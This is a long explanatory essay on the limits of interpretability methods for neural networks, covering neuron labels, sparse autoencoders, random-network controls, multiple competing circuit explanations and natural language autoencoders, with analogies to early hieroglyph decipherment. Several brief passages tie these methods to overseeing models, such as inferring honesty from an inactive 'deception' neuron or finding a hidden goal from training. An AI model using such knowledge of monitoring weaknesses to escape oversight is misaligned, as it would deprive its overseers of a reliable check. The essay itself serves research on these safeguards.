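To label a unit, researchers run a large collection of text or images through the network, record how strongly the unit responds to each item, and look at the items that produced the strongest responses. If the top twenty sentences all mention prison, they call the unit a "prison neuron". In 2023 a project at OpenAI used GPT-4 to label about 300,000 neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. People who check a label often look only at the top items too. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) describes perhaps the most common check, in which people see the strongest examples and judge whether the label fits them.

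In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed that a neuron's apparent meaning can change with the dataset used to study it. They studied BERT, a language model from Google, and looked at the examples that activated each neuron most strongly in one dataset at a time. Neuron 221 seemed to have a clear but different meaning in each of three datasets. On average, they found 2.5 patterns per neuron. They attributed this to the way BERT arranges sentences in its space of activations and to the datasets, each of which covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences. Directions picked at random looked as meaningful as the neurons did, so a coherent list of top examples is weak evidence that a neuron is special.

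The Egyptian water bird could mislead a student in the same way, by seeming to mean "son" in royal titles and "bird" in lists of poultry. The choice of text matters most when researchers want to predict what a network will do in situations unlike its training data. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that one reason for studying networks from the inside was to anticipate bad behaviour in such situations. A label that holds only for familiar kinds of text may fail there.

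### Two questions about a label

Suppose that a neuron is active on 1,000 sentences out of 100,000, and that the twenty strongest are all about prison. Of the other 980, only 180 are about prison, while 450 are about military service and 350 are about boarding school. The whole collection has 500 sentences about prison. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Question | Count | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
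| Do the strongest examples fit the label "prison"? | 20 of 20 | 100% |
| When the neuron is active, how often is the sentence about prison? | 200 of 1,000 | 20% |
| When the sentence is about prison, how often is the neuron active? | 200 of 500 | 40% |

The label is wrong for four out of five activations, and nobody could discover this from the top twenty sentences. In a random sample of twenty from the thousand, only about four would have been about prison.

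A label's *consistency* is how often the concept is present when the unit is active, here 20%. Its *coverage* is how often the unit is active when the concept is present, here 40%. (Oikarinen and colleagues call these recall and precision.) A bad label can do perfectly on either one. Their own example is a neuron that responds only to pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo:

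| Label | Consistency | Coverage | Overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dog | 67% | 100% | 67% |
| cat | 33% | 100% | 33% |
| pet | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| animal | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Overlap is the number of pictures that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one of these. Only overlap distinguishes "pet" from both "animal" and "dog", because "animal" scores as well as "pet" on consistency and "dog" scores as well on coverage. For the invented prison neuron, the overlap is 200 out of 1,300, or about 15%.

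Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two sanity checks on methods of scoring labels. In one, they made a neuron's correct label too narrow by removing it from a random half of the inputs it fitted. In the other, they made it too broad by adding it to as many wrong inputs as there were right ones. A sound score should fall in both cases, and they required a noticeable fall for more than 90% of neurons. Only five of the 18 scores met this standard, including overlap and ordinary correlation. The score based on the strongest inputs alone never fell when the label was too broad, because the wrongly labelled inputs were not among the strongest.

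The OpenAI project used correlation, which is one of the sound scores, but calculated it for each label on a mixture of five top examples and five random passages. With that mixture, correlation fails the check for labels that are too broad. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, explain why with the example of a neuron that responds only to "2000" but is labelled "2000 and 2001". Because "2001" is rare, the five random passages will almost never contain it, so the wrong label gets a perfect score.

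Huang and colleagues then tested 300 of the labels that had scored at least 0.8 out of 1. They wrote new sentences to fit each label and also searched for text that activated the neuron. Average coverage was 64% and average consistency was 50%. They also changed neurons' activations to test their effect on the model's answers. For example, they replaced a "years" neuron's activation with its value for a different year and checked whether the model's answer about the following year changed to match. They found no evidence that the neurons played the causal role their labels implied.

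### More features than neurons

According to an October 2023 essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. The leading explanation for why some neurons respond to unrelated inputs was *superposition*. In this theory, a network with more features to represent than neurons gives each feature a direction across several neurons, and these directions overlap.

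Two neurons are enough to show how this could work. Let the activations be pairs of numbers, and give "prison" the direction (1, 0), "bread" (−0.5, 0.87) and "chess" (−0.5, −0.87). These point to the corners of a triangle. The network can measure each feature by multiplying matching entries and adding up:

| Features present | Activations | Prison | Bread | Chess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
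| prison | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| prison and bread | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the network sets negative results to zero, it recovers one feature correctly and two features at half strength, but it recovers nothing when all three occur together. So the arrangement helps only if features are rare. It also makes individual neurons hard to label, since the first neuron's value changes with all three features.

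*God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, an Astral Codex Ten essay, describes a very small network that Anthropic researchers trained to represent 400 features with 30 neurons. When many features occurred at once, the network gave one neuron to each of 30 features and never learned the other 370. As the features became rarer, it began to pack four into every three neurons, and then three into every two, as in the triangle. The experiment shows that superposition can happen, but it can't show how common it is in a large language model.

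If superposition is common, researchers need a way to recover the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to learn them from the activations. Let **x** be the list of activations in one layer and **z** a much longer list of feature strengths. The SAE calculates

**z** = σ(**W₁x** + **b₁**)

**x̂** = **W₂z** + **b₂**

where σ is a function that allows no negative strengths and sets most of them to zero, and **x̂** is the SAE's attempt to rebuild **x**. Each column of **W₂** is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts both **W**s and both **b**s to make this quantity as small as possible:

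‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + α · R(**z**)

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activations. The second is a penalty for using features, such as the sum of their strengths, and α sets its weight. TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest strengths.

The formula rewards an SAE for rebuilding activations accurately from a few parts, but it has no term for what those parts mean. Researchers hope the parts will turn out to be the concepts the network uses, but there may be many ways to divide the activations that score about equally well.

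### Different runs, different features

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. They paired each feature in one SAE with its best match in another and counted it as shared if the two directions were close enough. In an SAE with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared. Two SAEs trained on a much smaller model, Pythia 160M, shared 42%. Even when they trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the other eight.

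Some of the unshared features are meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 out of 1 when a model used it to pick out the text that activated the feature. The nearest feature in the other SAE responded to odd characters inside longer words. Someone with only the first SAE would have had good reason to think that the network had a feature for Supreme Court citations, while someone with only the second would have had no reason to suspect it. Neither would have had an equivalent of the carved outline that could have shown Kircher he had split one bird into two signs.

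Later work makes the disagreement look less serious. For *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. On average, a feature had about a 75% chance of turning up again in another run. Most features recurred either in nearly every run or in almost none, and the second group was smaller. Removing a given number of stable features damaged the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features also tended to respond to surface details, with 39% of their labels mentioning a substring, compared with 11% for stable features.

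Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features together cover much the same region of activation space in every run. Similarly, two surveyors can both correctly describe every place on a map, even if one measures distance north and east and the other measures northeast and northwest. If some features are like these directions, it makes no sense to ask which run found the real ones. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, conclude that SAE features are not a unique decomposition of a network's activity, and that researchers should treat their choice of unit as a hypothesis to test.

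The difference between 30% and 75% is probably partly due to size. Paulo and Belrose found that larger SAEs shared fewer features, and the SAE trained on Llama had eight times as many features as those trained on GPT-2. They also found more agreement after longer training and with some other SAE designs. But even perfect agreement between runs would not prove that the features were right, since every run uses the same formula and could produce the same error, much as three of the sealed cuneiform translations shared a wrong reading. An SAE can also find features with plausible labels in a network with random weights, which has learned nothing.

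### The return to neurons

Researchers turned to SAEs because neurons seemed too hard to interpret, a view that some began to dispute in 2026. In January, Arora and colleagues reported that they could describe a model's computations with as few active neurons as SAE features. In October, Cammarata went further and argued that the messy neurons in the field's favourite early image model came from flaws in its design, made worse by weak tools, rather than from superposition. With an improved design, and the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the model's last layer became easy to interpret, whereas earlier work had found almost none that were.

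For language models, Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% had two related functions, and Cammarata could not yet explain the remaining 2–4%. In 2023, the OpenAI labelling project, which Cammarata had started, found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

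Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, offer another reason why neurons seemed harder to interpret than they are. Researchers had mostly asked what makes a neuron active, whereas Shone and Dunlap asked what the neuron then contributes to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model is active both for a question about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel (John). No sensible concept covers both topics, but in each case the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". An automatic label based on the neuron's inputs doesn't mention John.

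This neuron is somewhat like the hare sign in Egyptian writing, which appears in words that share a sound but not a meaning. In both cases, people who looked for a shared idea missed a simple function.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. This is partly because a neuron always adds the same list of numbers to the model's running total, multiplied by its activation, as they explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026). It can add more or less of that list, or subtract it, but it can't switch to a different one. The design doesn't guarantee that the list will mean anything to a person, but they found that it usually corresponds to something recognisable. This doesn't establish how many kinds of situation activate the neuron.

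*NeuronScope* (2026), by contrast, starts from the observation that many neurons respond to several distinct patterns. Its method separates these patterns, and in three open models it produced labels that matched activations better than one-step labelling did. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each word or piece of a word to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number, from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 286,000 in the largest. Nobody could read an explanation with 286,000 parts, even if every neuron had a perfect label. The post does not test the 90% figure, but inneratom-ai plans to.

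### Is one main job one meaning?

Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what qualifies as "one thing". One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and more weakly to other voyages, steam engines and further technology of the period. People who agree about every activation could still describe this neuron differently. Someone who counts only the strong activations will say it means "Titanic", while someone who counts them all might say it means "the age of steamships" or that it has several meanings.

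There is a good argument for giving strong activations more weight. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a related model, and its average prediction error rose by only 2.9%. But a small average increase can hide rare cases that matter. The researchers describe a neuron for Colorado that occasionally relates to tornadoes instead, and they say that some neurons have unrelated meanings. They claim that a neuron's important activations serve a small set of functions, which is weaker than claiming that each neuron means one thing.

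Their labels also did well on some demanding tests. A model that saw only a neuron's label could write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens (words or pieces of words). It could also predict with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron, but the comparison was with random text, which is an easy contrast. If a neuron responds only to Colorado, the label "western states" is slightly too broad, yet it would still separate passages about Colorado from most random text. A passage about Utah would be a better test of that label.

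A single label can also be contrived. The invented neuron for prison, military service and boarding school could be said to represent three ideas, or just one, "long absences from home". Cammarata reports a similar case in a real network. A neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Written out, this chain resembles Horapollo's route from a vulture to two drachmas. But Cammarata can watch neurons develop during training and see whether the links appear in that order, whereas Horapollo had no record of how the vulture got its meanings.

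Without such a record, a researcher can still test a unifying label on cases that weren't used to come up with it. If the invented neuron responds to long absences from home, it should also be active for lighthouse keepers and sanatorium patients, but inactive for prison architecture, which the label "prison" would include.

A neuron can be useful before anyone settles what it means. Shone and Dunlap picked out neurons that detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For that purpose, the neuron only has to be active on most of the harmful text and little else. But someone who wants to infer that a model is being honest because its "deception" neuron is inactive needs that neuron to be active on nearly all deception. A list of the neuron's strongest examples, however consistent, gives no information about the deceptions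 it missed.

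## Can an explanation that fits a network still be wrong?

A label can match a neuron's activations, including the weak ones, and still not show what the network learned, because the same labelling method might work as well on a network that had learned nothing. Even when a network has learned a great deal, a very different explanation might fit it equally well. Kircher's readings had both problems. He found theology in signs that an engraver had made up, and the real signs supported his translations no better than countless others he could have written.

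### Meaning where nothing was learned

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found places in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions. This happened because the analysis ran many tests without correcting for their number, which was a mistake. If each test has a one-in-twenty chance of a false alarm, a thousand tests on noise will produce about fifty false alarms.

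*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a similar experiment on BERT with random weights instead of trained ones. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through this network, averaged the activations over each sentence and looked for patterns that correlated with whether the review was positive. Some correlations passed the usual significance threshold, but the researchers had deliberately left out the correction for multiple tests, and they don't expect these correlations to survive it.

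They also trained a probe to predict from the activations whether a review was positive, and it did better than guessing on sentences it had not seen. Correcting for multiple tests doesn't remove this result. But even a random network turns "awful" and "superb" into different lists of numbers. These lists preserve information that was already in the words, so a probe can learn which numbers go with bad reviews.

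A probe's score therefore needs comparing with its score on random networks, not only with guessing. The test has three steps:

1. Run the method on the trained network and record the score.
2. Give the network random weights, run the same method again, and repeat this *B* times.
3. Count the random networks that scored at least as well as the trained one, add one, and divide by *B* + 1.

The result is the p-value, the probability of doing at least this well if training had made no difference. With 100 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

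The researchers applied this test to three probes. The first used 1,000 film-review sentences and beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer of the trained BERT, but at no layer could its results be distinguished from those for the random networks. The second predicted each word's part of speech, and only the middle layers passed. The third predicted the map locations of places from the activations of a small Pythia model. The model's embeddings, the lists of numbers it first assigns to words, already accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers lowered the figure to about 38%, while the trained network's final layers did clearly better than the random ones.

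So the control doesn't reject everything. The film-review result shows only that doing better than guessing was poor evidence of learning. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since its advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers and a larger test might confirm that advantage.

The same paper separates four ways for an explanation to fail. Each has a counterpart in the history of hieroglyphs:

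| Failure | What goes wrong | Egyptian counterpart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| estimation error | the result changes with the sample, the random start or the number of tests | Kircher built a calendar on four knots that other carvings of the sign lack |
| misspecification | even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly | Åkerblad looked for an alphabet in demotic, which isn't alphabetic |
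| non-identifiability | several incompatible explanations fit equally well | Young and Champollion could both spell "Ptolemy" |
| mismatch between measurement and claim | the measured quantity isn't what the claim is about | Kircher restored missing signs correctly, which didn't show he could read them |

The random BERT combines estimation error with a mismatch, since a probe's success doesn't show that the network *computes* sentiment.

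### Birds, edges and features

Random-network controls are older than the current work on language models. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested methods for highlighting the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. They randomised an image classifier's weights, starting at the output and working back, and checked whether the highlighting changed. Two popular methods, Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, produced the same highlighting however much of the network they had randomised. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the test because their highlighting changed.

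Some maps changed numerically but still showed the outline of a bird. Such an outline is easy to mistake for a good explanation, because a person would look at the bird too. An edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in an image without using a trained network, produced very similar pictures.

The researchers also trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise the answers. On a handwritten zero, Guided BackProp still highlighted most of the digit, although its shape was now unrelated to its label.

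*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied that the outcome depends on the task. When a picture contains several objects and only one determines the right answer, Guided BackProp highlights that object, and its map differs from a random network's. In a picture of a lone bird, there is little else to highlight. This is a fair objection to rejecting a method based on one kind of picture. The new test still supports the use of controls, because it also compares trained networks with a random one.

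Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, brought the control to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on several randomised versions of each:

| Version | Embeddings | Other weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| trained | trained | trained |
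| partly randomised | trained | random |
| fully randomised | random | random |
| before training | the model's own starting values | the model's own starting values |
| control | fresh noise at every occurrence of a word | trained |

The researchers sampled 100 features from each SAE and used a language model to write a label for each one. A model was then given the label and some passages with marked words, and had to pick out the passages where the marks matched the feature's real activity. In the largest Pythia model, labels for the trained and randomised versions got overlapping scores. Only the control, which represented a word differently each time it appeared, scored close to chance. In the smallest model, labels for the randomised versions scored noticeably lower than those for the trained version.

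One feature from a fully randomised network was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The feature responded to a string of letters, but its automatic label described nouns for "individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". Kircher similarly read ideas into the emperor's title on the Pamphilian obelisk, although the signs there did spell words.

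Features from the randomised networks were mostly active on one word or a few, at every depth. In the trained network, features in later layers were active on a wider range of words, and some of these features still had accurate labels. The scores did not reflect this difference. The experiment therefore shows that a high average label score can come from features that did not result from training the network, but not that SAEs find nothing in trained networks.

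Heap and colleagues also consider whether the features in random networks might be real. Suppose that each word's embedding **x** is a combination of a few active features, **x** = **Dz**, where **z** lists their strengths and the columns of **D** are their directions. If a random layer multiplies this by a matrix **W**, the result is

**Wx** = **W**(**Dz**) = (**WD**)**z**

The change affects only the directions, so the feature strengths **z** stay the same and an SAE trained on the output could recover them correctly. A real network also has steps that are not simple multiplication, but in toy experiments a small random network preserved this structure or even made it more pronounced. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect explains their main result.

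On this account, the comparison with the dead salmon is slightly misleading, because the activity in the salmon's brain was noise, while a feature for "Stark" tracks a real regularity in the text. The feature accurately describes the input, but someone could mistake it for a discovery about the network. That mistake may be harmless in a catalogue of features, but not if the aim is to find out whether training has given a model a hidden goal.

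### Randomising the tool

Another way to test an SAE is to leave the network alone and randomise part of the SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did this on trained Gemma and Llama models. In one version they fixed the feature directions at random values. In another they fixed the weights that decide when each feature is active. In a third they let the directions change during training, but kept them close to their random starting points. If the standard scores measured whether an SAE had found the network's own features, these handicapped versions should have done much worse. They did not:

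| Test | Handicapped SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| accuracy of automatic labels | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| predicting a concept from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The last row is the most surprising, because it involves changing activations and seeing what the model then does.

The third version, however, could still learn a good deal. Its directions only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). A direction within this limit can have a similarity of up to 0.6 with a meaningful direction at right angles to its starting point, compared with about 0.02 for two typical random directions in the Gemma model's 2,304 dimensions. The third version's success is therefore weaker evidence against the tests than the success of a version with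 fixed directions.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on data whose true features they knew. They invented 3,200 features, combined about 20 at a time into lists of 100 numbers, and trained four kinds of SAE on the results. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four SAEs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. But three of them found only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, and the best found 43%. When every feature was equally common, one design found 99.9% of them, while another, which rebuilt the data reasonably well, found only three. An SAE can therefore reconstruct data well whether it has found nearly all the features or almost none.

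### One network, many explanations

If a network has learned its task and several explanations of how it does so pass the random controls, those controls can't show which explanation is right. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if the evidence is compatible with only one value of it. By analogy, an explanation is identifiable if no other explanation of the same kind fits equally well.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a very small example. A network receives an input *X*, which is 0 or 1. Two internal units, *A* and *B*, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. To find the circuit responsible, a researcher sets every unit outside a proposed circuit to 0 and checks whether the output still equals *X*:

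| Proposed circuit | Output still equals *X*? | Prediction for *X* = 0 if someone sets *A* to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *A* alone | yes | 1 (correct) |
| *B* alone | yes | 0 (wrong) |
| *A* and *B* | yes | 1 (correct) |
| neither | no | 0 (wrong) |

Three circuits pass the usual check. Choosing the simplest circuit would rule out the third, which has both units and is the most accurate, but it can't decide between the other two, because *A* and *B* are interchangeable. The researcher can identify the right circuit by setting *A* to 1 and then, separately, *B* to 1, since only the circuit with both units predicts both results. But this works because we already know where the two paths are. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions would distinguish the competing circuits.

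In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the competing explanations for networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their first network had two hidden layers of three neurons and had learned XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and an average of 535.8 ways to interpret each circuit as a set of logic gates, or about 45,500 explanations in all. They also tried the opposite approach, starting from just two candidate algorithms and looking for them in the network, and found 159 places where one or the other fitted perfectly.

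It is easy to see where some of the interpretations come from. Suppose that one neuron has these activations (the numbers are invented), and that a researcher wants to read it as a logic gate:

| Inputs | Activation | Counting above 0.3 as 1 | Counting above 0.7 as 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

The neuron computes "or" with the lower threshold but "and" with the higher one. Both readings fit every activation, and the rest of the circuit doesn't always rule one out.

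Larger networks had more explanations. As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions, presumably because less of the network was spare. Large language models learn many more tasks but also have far more neurons, so we can't tell from these results which effect would be stronger.

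The counts partly exaggerate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, and many of the circuits may differ by only a connection or two. Someone who wants to know *how* the network computes XOR may not care about such differences. But the counts are also too low, because the search left out larger circuits and any gate spread over several neurons.

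Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, but the researchers searched the last few layers of a bigger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 circuits. They concede that this network is still a toy, but think others must show why the problem would disappear at scale. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that most circuit studies look at a single model, so researchers usually don't know whether a circuit would reappear in a copy trained from a different random start.

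### Any algorithm in any network

Causal abstraction is a stricter standard for saying that a network carries out an algorithm. The researcher proposes an algorithm and an *alignment map*, which translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. The researcher then replaces a variable's value with its value from another input and checks whether the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts.

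The correct next word in "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" is "Juana". One possible explanation of how a network gets this right is that it stores whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. If so, the network should answer "Kristi" when a researcher replaces the stored value with one from a sentence whose giver is named first. The explanation's score is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

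Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without limits on the alignment map, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs it. The theorem has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs form a list, perhaps an endless one, as all pieces of text do.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
3. From every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
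4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
5. The network gives the right answers.

Under the second assumption, every input leaves its own trace, so a complicated enough map can treat each input as a separate case and translate it into whatever the algorithm requires. The third assumption then guarantees that some activations will produce the predicted answer after a swap. The perfect score reflects the map's complexity, and a rival algorithm would score just as high.

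In experiments, even the fifth assumption was unnecessary. With a flexible map, the algorithm for Juana and Kristi scored 100% on Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. In a model with 410 million parameters, which began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, the most flexible map scored almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. Linear maps, which can only rotate or reflect the activations, came close to a perfect score only once the model had finished training.

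Researchers can avoid the problem by allowing only linear maps, and most do. But this assumes that the network stores information linearly without showing that it does, and some evidence suggests that networks store certain information in other ways. Sutter and colleagues find the linear results more convincing but admit that they can't formally say why.

They also found a more promising restriction, which was to test the map on sentences containing names not used to fit it. The flexible map scored low on these sentences. The theorem proves only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone can use a limited sample to find one that also works on new inputs. A map that treats every input as a separate case provides no way to handle inputs outside that sample.

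### How much text settles a reading?

Cryptography has a formula for a related problem. In a simple substitution cipher, each letter of the alphabet stands for another throughout the message. A very short message has many possible solutions, and a long one has only one. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated where the change comes:

*U* = *H*(*K*) / *D*

*H*(*K*) is the uncertainty about the key, in bits. If all keys are equally likely, it is the base-2 logarithm of the number of keys. *D* is the redundancy of the language, which is how much its patterns narrow the possibilities, in bits per letter. *U* is the *unicity distance*, the length at which only one key should still give sensible text.

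There are 26 × 25 × … × 1 ways to rearrange the alphabet, so *H*(*K*) is about 88.4 bits. A letter chosen at random from 26 carries 4.7 bits, but a letter of English carries only about 1.5, because the letters around it make it partly predictable. The difference, *D*, is 3.2 bits per letter. Pommerening, in *Theoretical Security*, divides 88.4 by 3.2 and gets 27.6, or about 28 letters.

After *n* letters, roughly 2 to the power *H*(*K*) − *nD* keys still give sensible text:

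| Letters of cipher | Keys that still make sense |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | about 10¹⁷ |
| 20 | about 22 million |
| 28 | fewer than one besides the right key |

These figures are averages, and *Unicity Distance*, a set of lecture notes, derives them as a lower bound. They also depend on what counts as a different key. A short message doesn't contain every letter, and if keys that differ only in the missing letters count as the same, the course notes *Information Theory* (2005) calculate a figure of about 22 letters, using a slightly lower value for redundancy. *Revisiting the Unicity Distance through a Channel Transmission Perspective* (2024) derives Shannon's formula differently, by treating the cipher as noise on a line and working out how much text reliable communication needs.

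Under any of these assumptions, a solver fixes the key once and can't change it afterwards, so each further letter is another chance for a wrong key to produce nonsense.

Now suppose that a reader may choose among *m* meanings afresh at every occurrence of a sign. The "key" is then the whole series of choices, and it gets longer with the text:

*H*(*K*) = *n* log₂ *m*

If a text has *n* signs and each sign has *m* possible meanings, the number of sensible readings is roughly 2 to the power *n*(log₂ *m* − *D*). Here *D* is the number of bits by which requiring the reading to make sense narrows the choice at each sign. If log₂ *m* is larger than *D*, the number of sensible readings grows with every sign, so more text makes the reading less certain.

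With ten meanings and 100 signs, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible readings, before anyone asks which of them make sense. How many do depends on how many of the ten meanings would fit at a typical sign:

| Meanings that fit at each sign | Readings of 100 signs that make sense |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 10¹⁰⁰ |
| 5 | about 8 × 10⁶⁹ |
| 2 | about 10³⁰ |
| 1 | 1 |

Doubling the length of the text squares every figure in the right-hand column. Only the last is unaffected.

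Suppose instead that the reader must use a fixed dictionary, giving each of the text's 25 different signs one of ten meanings and keeping to it. There are 10²⁵ possible dictionaries, whether the text has 100 signs or 10,000. Even if a wrong dictionary has a 50% chance of making sense at each sign, so that *D* is one bit, the unicity distance is about 83 signs. With the same *D* but a free choice of meaning at every sign, there would be no unicity distance, however long the text.

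The calculation assumes that every meaning is equally available, that the meaning chosen for one sign doesn't affect which meanings fit the others, and that there is a definite line between sense and nonsense. None of these assumptions is quite true of a real text. A script whose signs vary in meaning can also still be readable, as long as something other than the reader's preference rules out the alternatives. Egyptian and Akkadian signs vary in this way, but scholars can read both scripts because the grammar, the vocabulary and the neighbouring signs usually leave one possibility.

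The figures only illustrate Kircher's case. He mostly gave a sign the same value each time, but he was free to choose the verbs and the connections between the nouns. If he had ten ways to work each noun into a sentence, the number of possible readings is the same as if each sign had ten meanings. Almost any combination of moisture, watchfulness and Anubis could pass for theology, so requiring the result to make sense ruled out very few readings. A longer inscription would have given him more to translate without testing what he had already translated.

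The argument applies even more loosely to networks, since activations are not a text and nobody has measured anything like *D* for explanations of them. But Sutter's flexible maps have the same weakness, because a map with a separate rule for each input adds a new choice with every example. A researcher also adds choices by reading a neuron as "prison" in one passage and "boarding school" in the next, with no rule for when each applies. More passages help only if the researcher settles the rule before looking at them.

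### Does there have to be one right explanation?

Some philosophers of science would say that none of this matters much, because an explanation is good if it helps people predict and control something, and two such explanations can coexist. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions.

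*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sympathises with this view but asks researchers to report all the explanations that fit, or at least to say that there are several, rather than only the one their method returned. The proposal should also suit those who think a network has one true algorithm, since they can't claim to have found it while another explanation fits the same evidence.

The comparison with mechanics is reassuring only if rival explanations make the same predictions about everything anyone will want to do. Explanations of networks often match only on the inputs and interventions researchers have tried. In the network with two copying units, the explanation "*A* alone" passes the usual check perfectly. But if an engineer believed it and removed *A* to stop an unwanted behaviour, the behaviour would continue through *B*.

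## Can activations be translated into sentences, and are the sentences true?

Most explanations of neural networks are short labels or small diagrams. Since May 2026, interpretability researchers have also been able to produce whole paragraphs, as Kircher did for hieroglyphs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built *natural language autoencoders*, which translate a single activation of a language model into a few lines of English. They gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". The translation of the model's activation at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit, and the model then wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

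Nobody knows the correct translation of an activation, so there are no right answers to train on. The researchers instead use two models. The *verbalizer* turns the activation into text, and the *reconstructor* tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone.

### The round trip

Training repeats four steps:

1. The researchers run ordinary text through the model they want to study and copy out an activation. They never change this model.
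2. The verbalizer, a copy of the same model, gets a fixed instruction to describe an activation, with the activation itself inserted in place of one word. It writes four or five short passages.
3. The reconstructor, a copy that keeps only the model's earlier layers, reads these passages and returns a list of numbers.
4. Training makes the verbalizer more likely to write texts that lead to small errors, and adjusts the reconstructor so that it comes closer next time.

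A verbalizer that starts as a plain copy of the model writes nonsense, because it has never been trained on input with an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start. They show another model, Claude Opus 4.5, pieces of text that break off at a random point, and ask what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" there. The verbalizer learns to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. Claude sees only the text, not the activations, so its guesses describe the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that their instruction is leading and introduces biases they did not study carefully. During later training, a penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style it learned in the warm start.

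### What the score measures

The usual score is the *fraction of variance explained*, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

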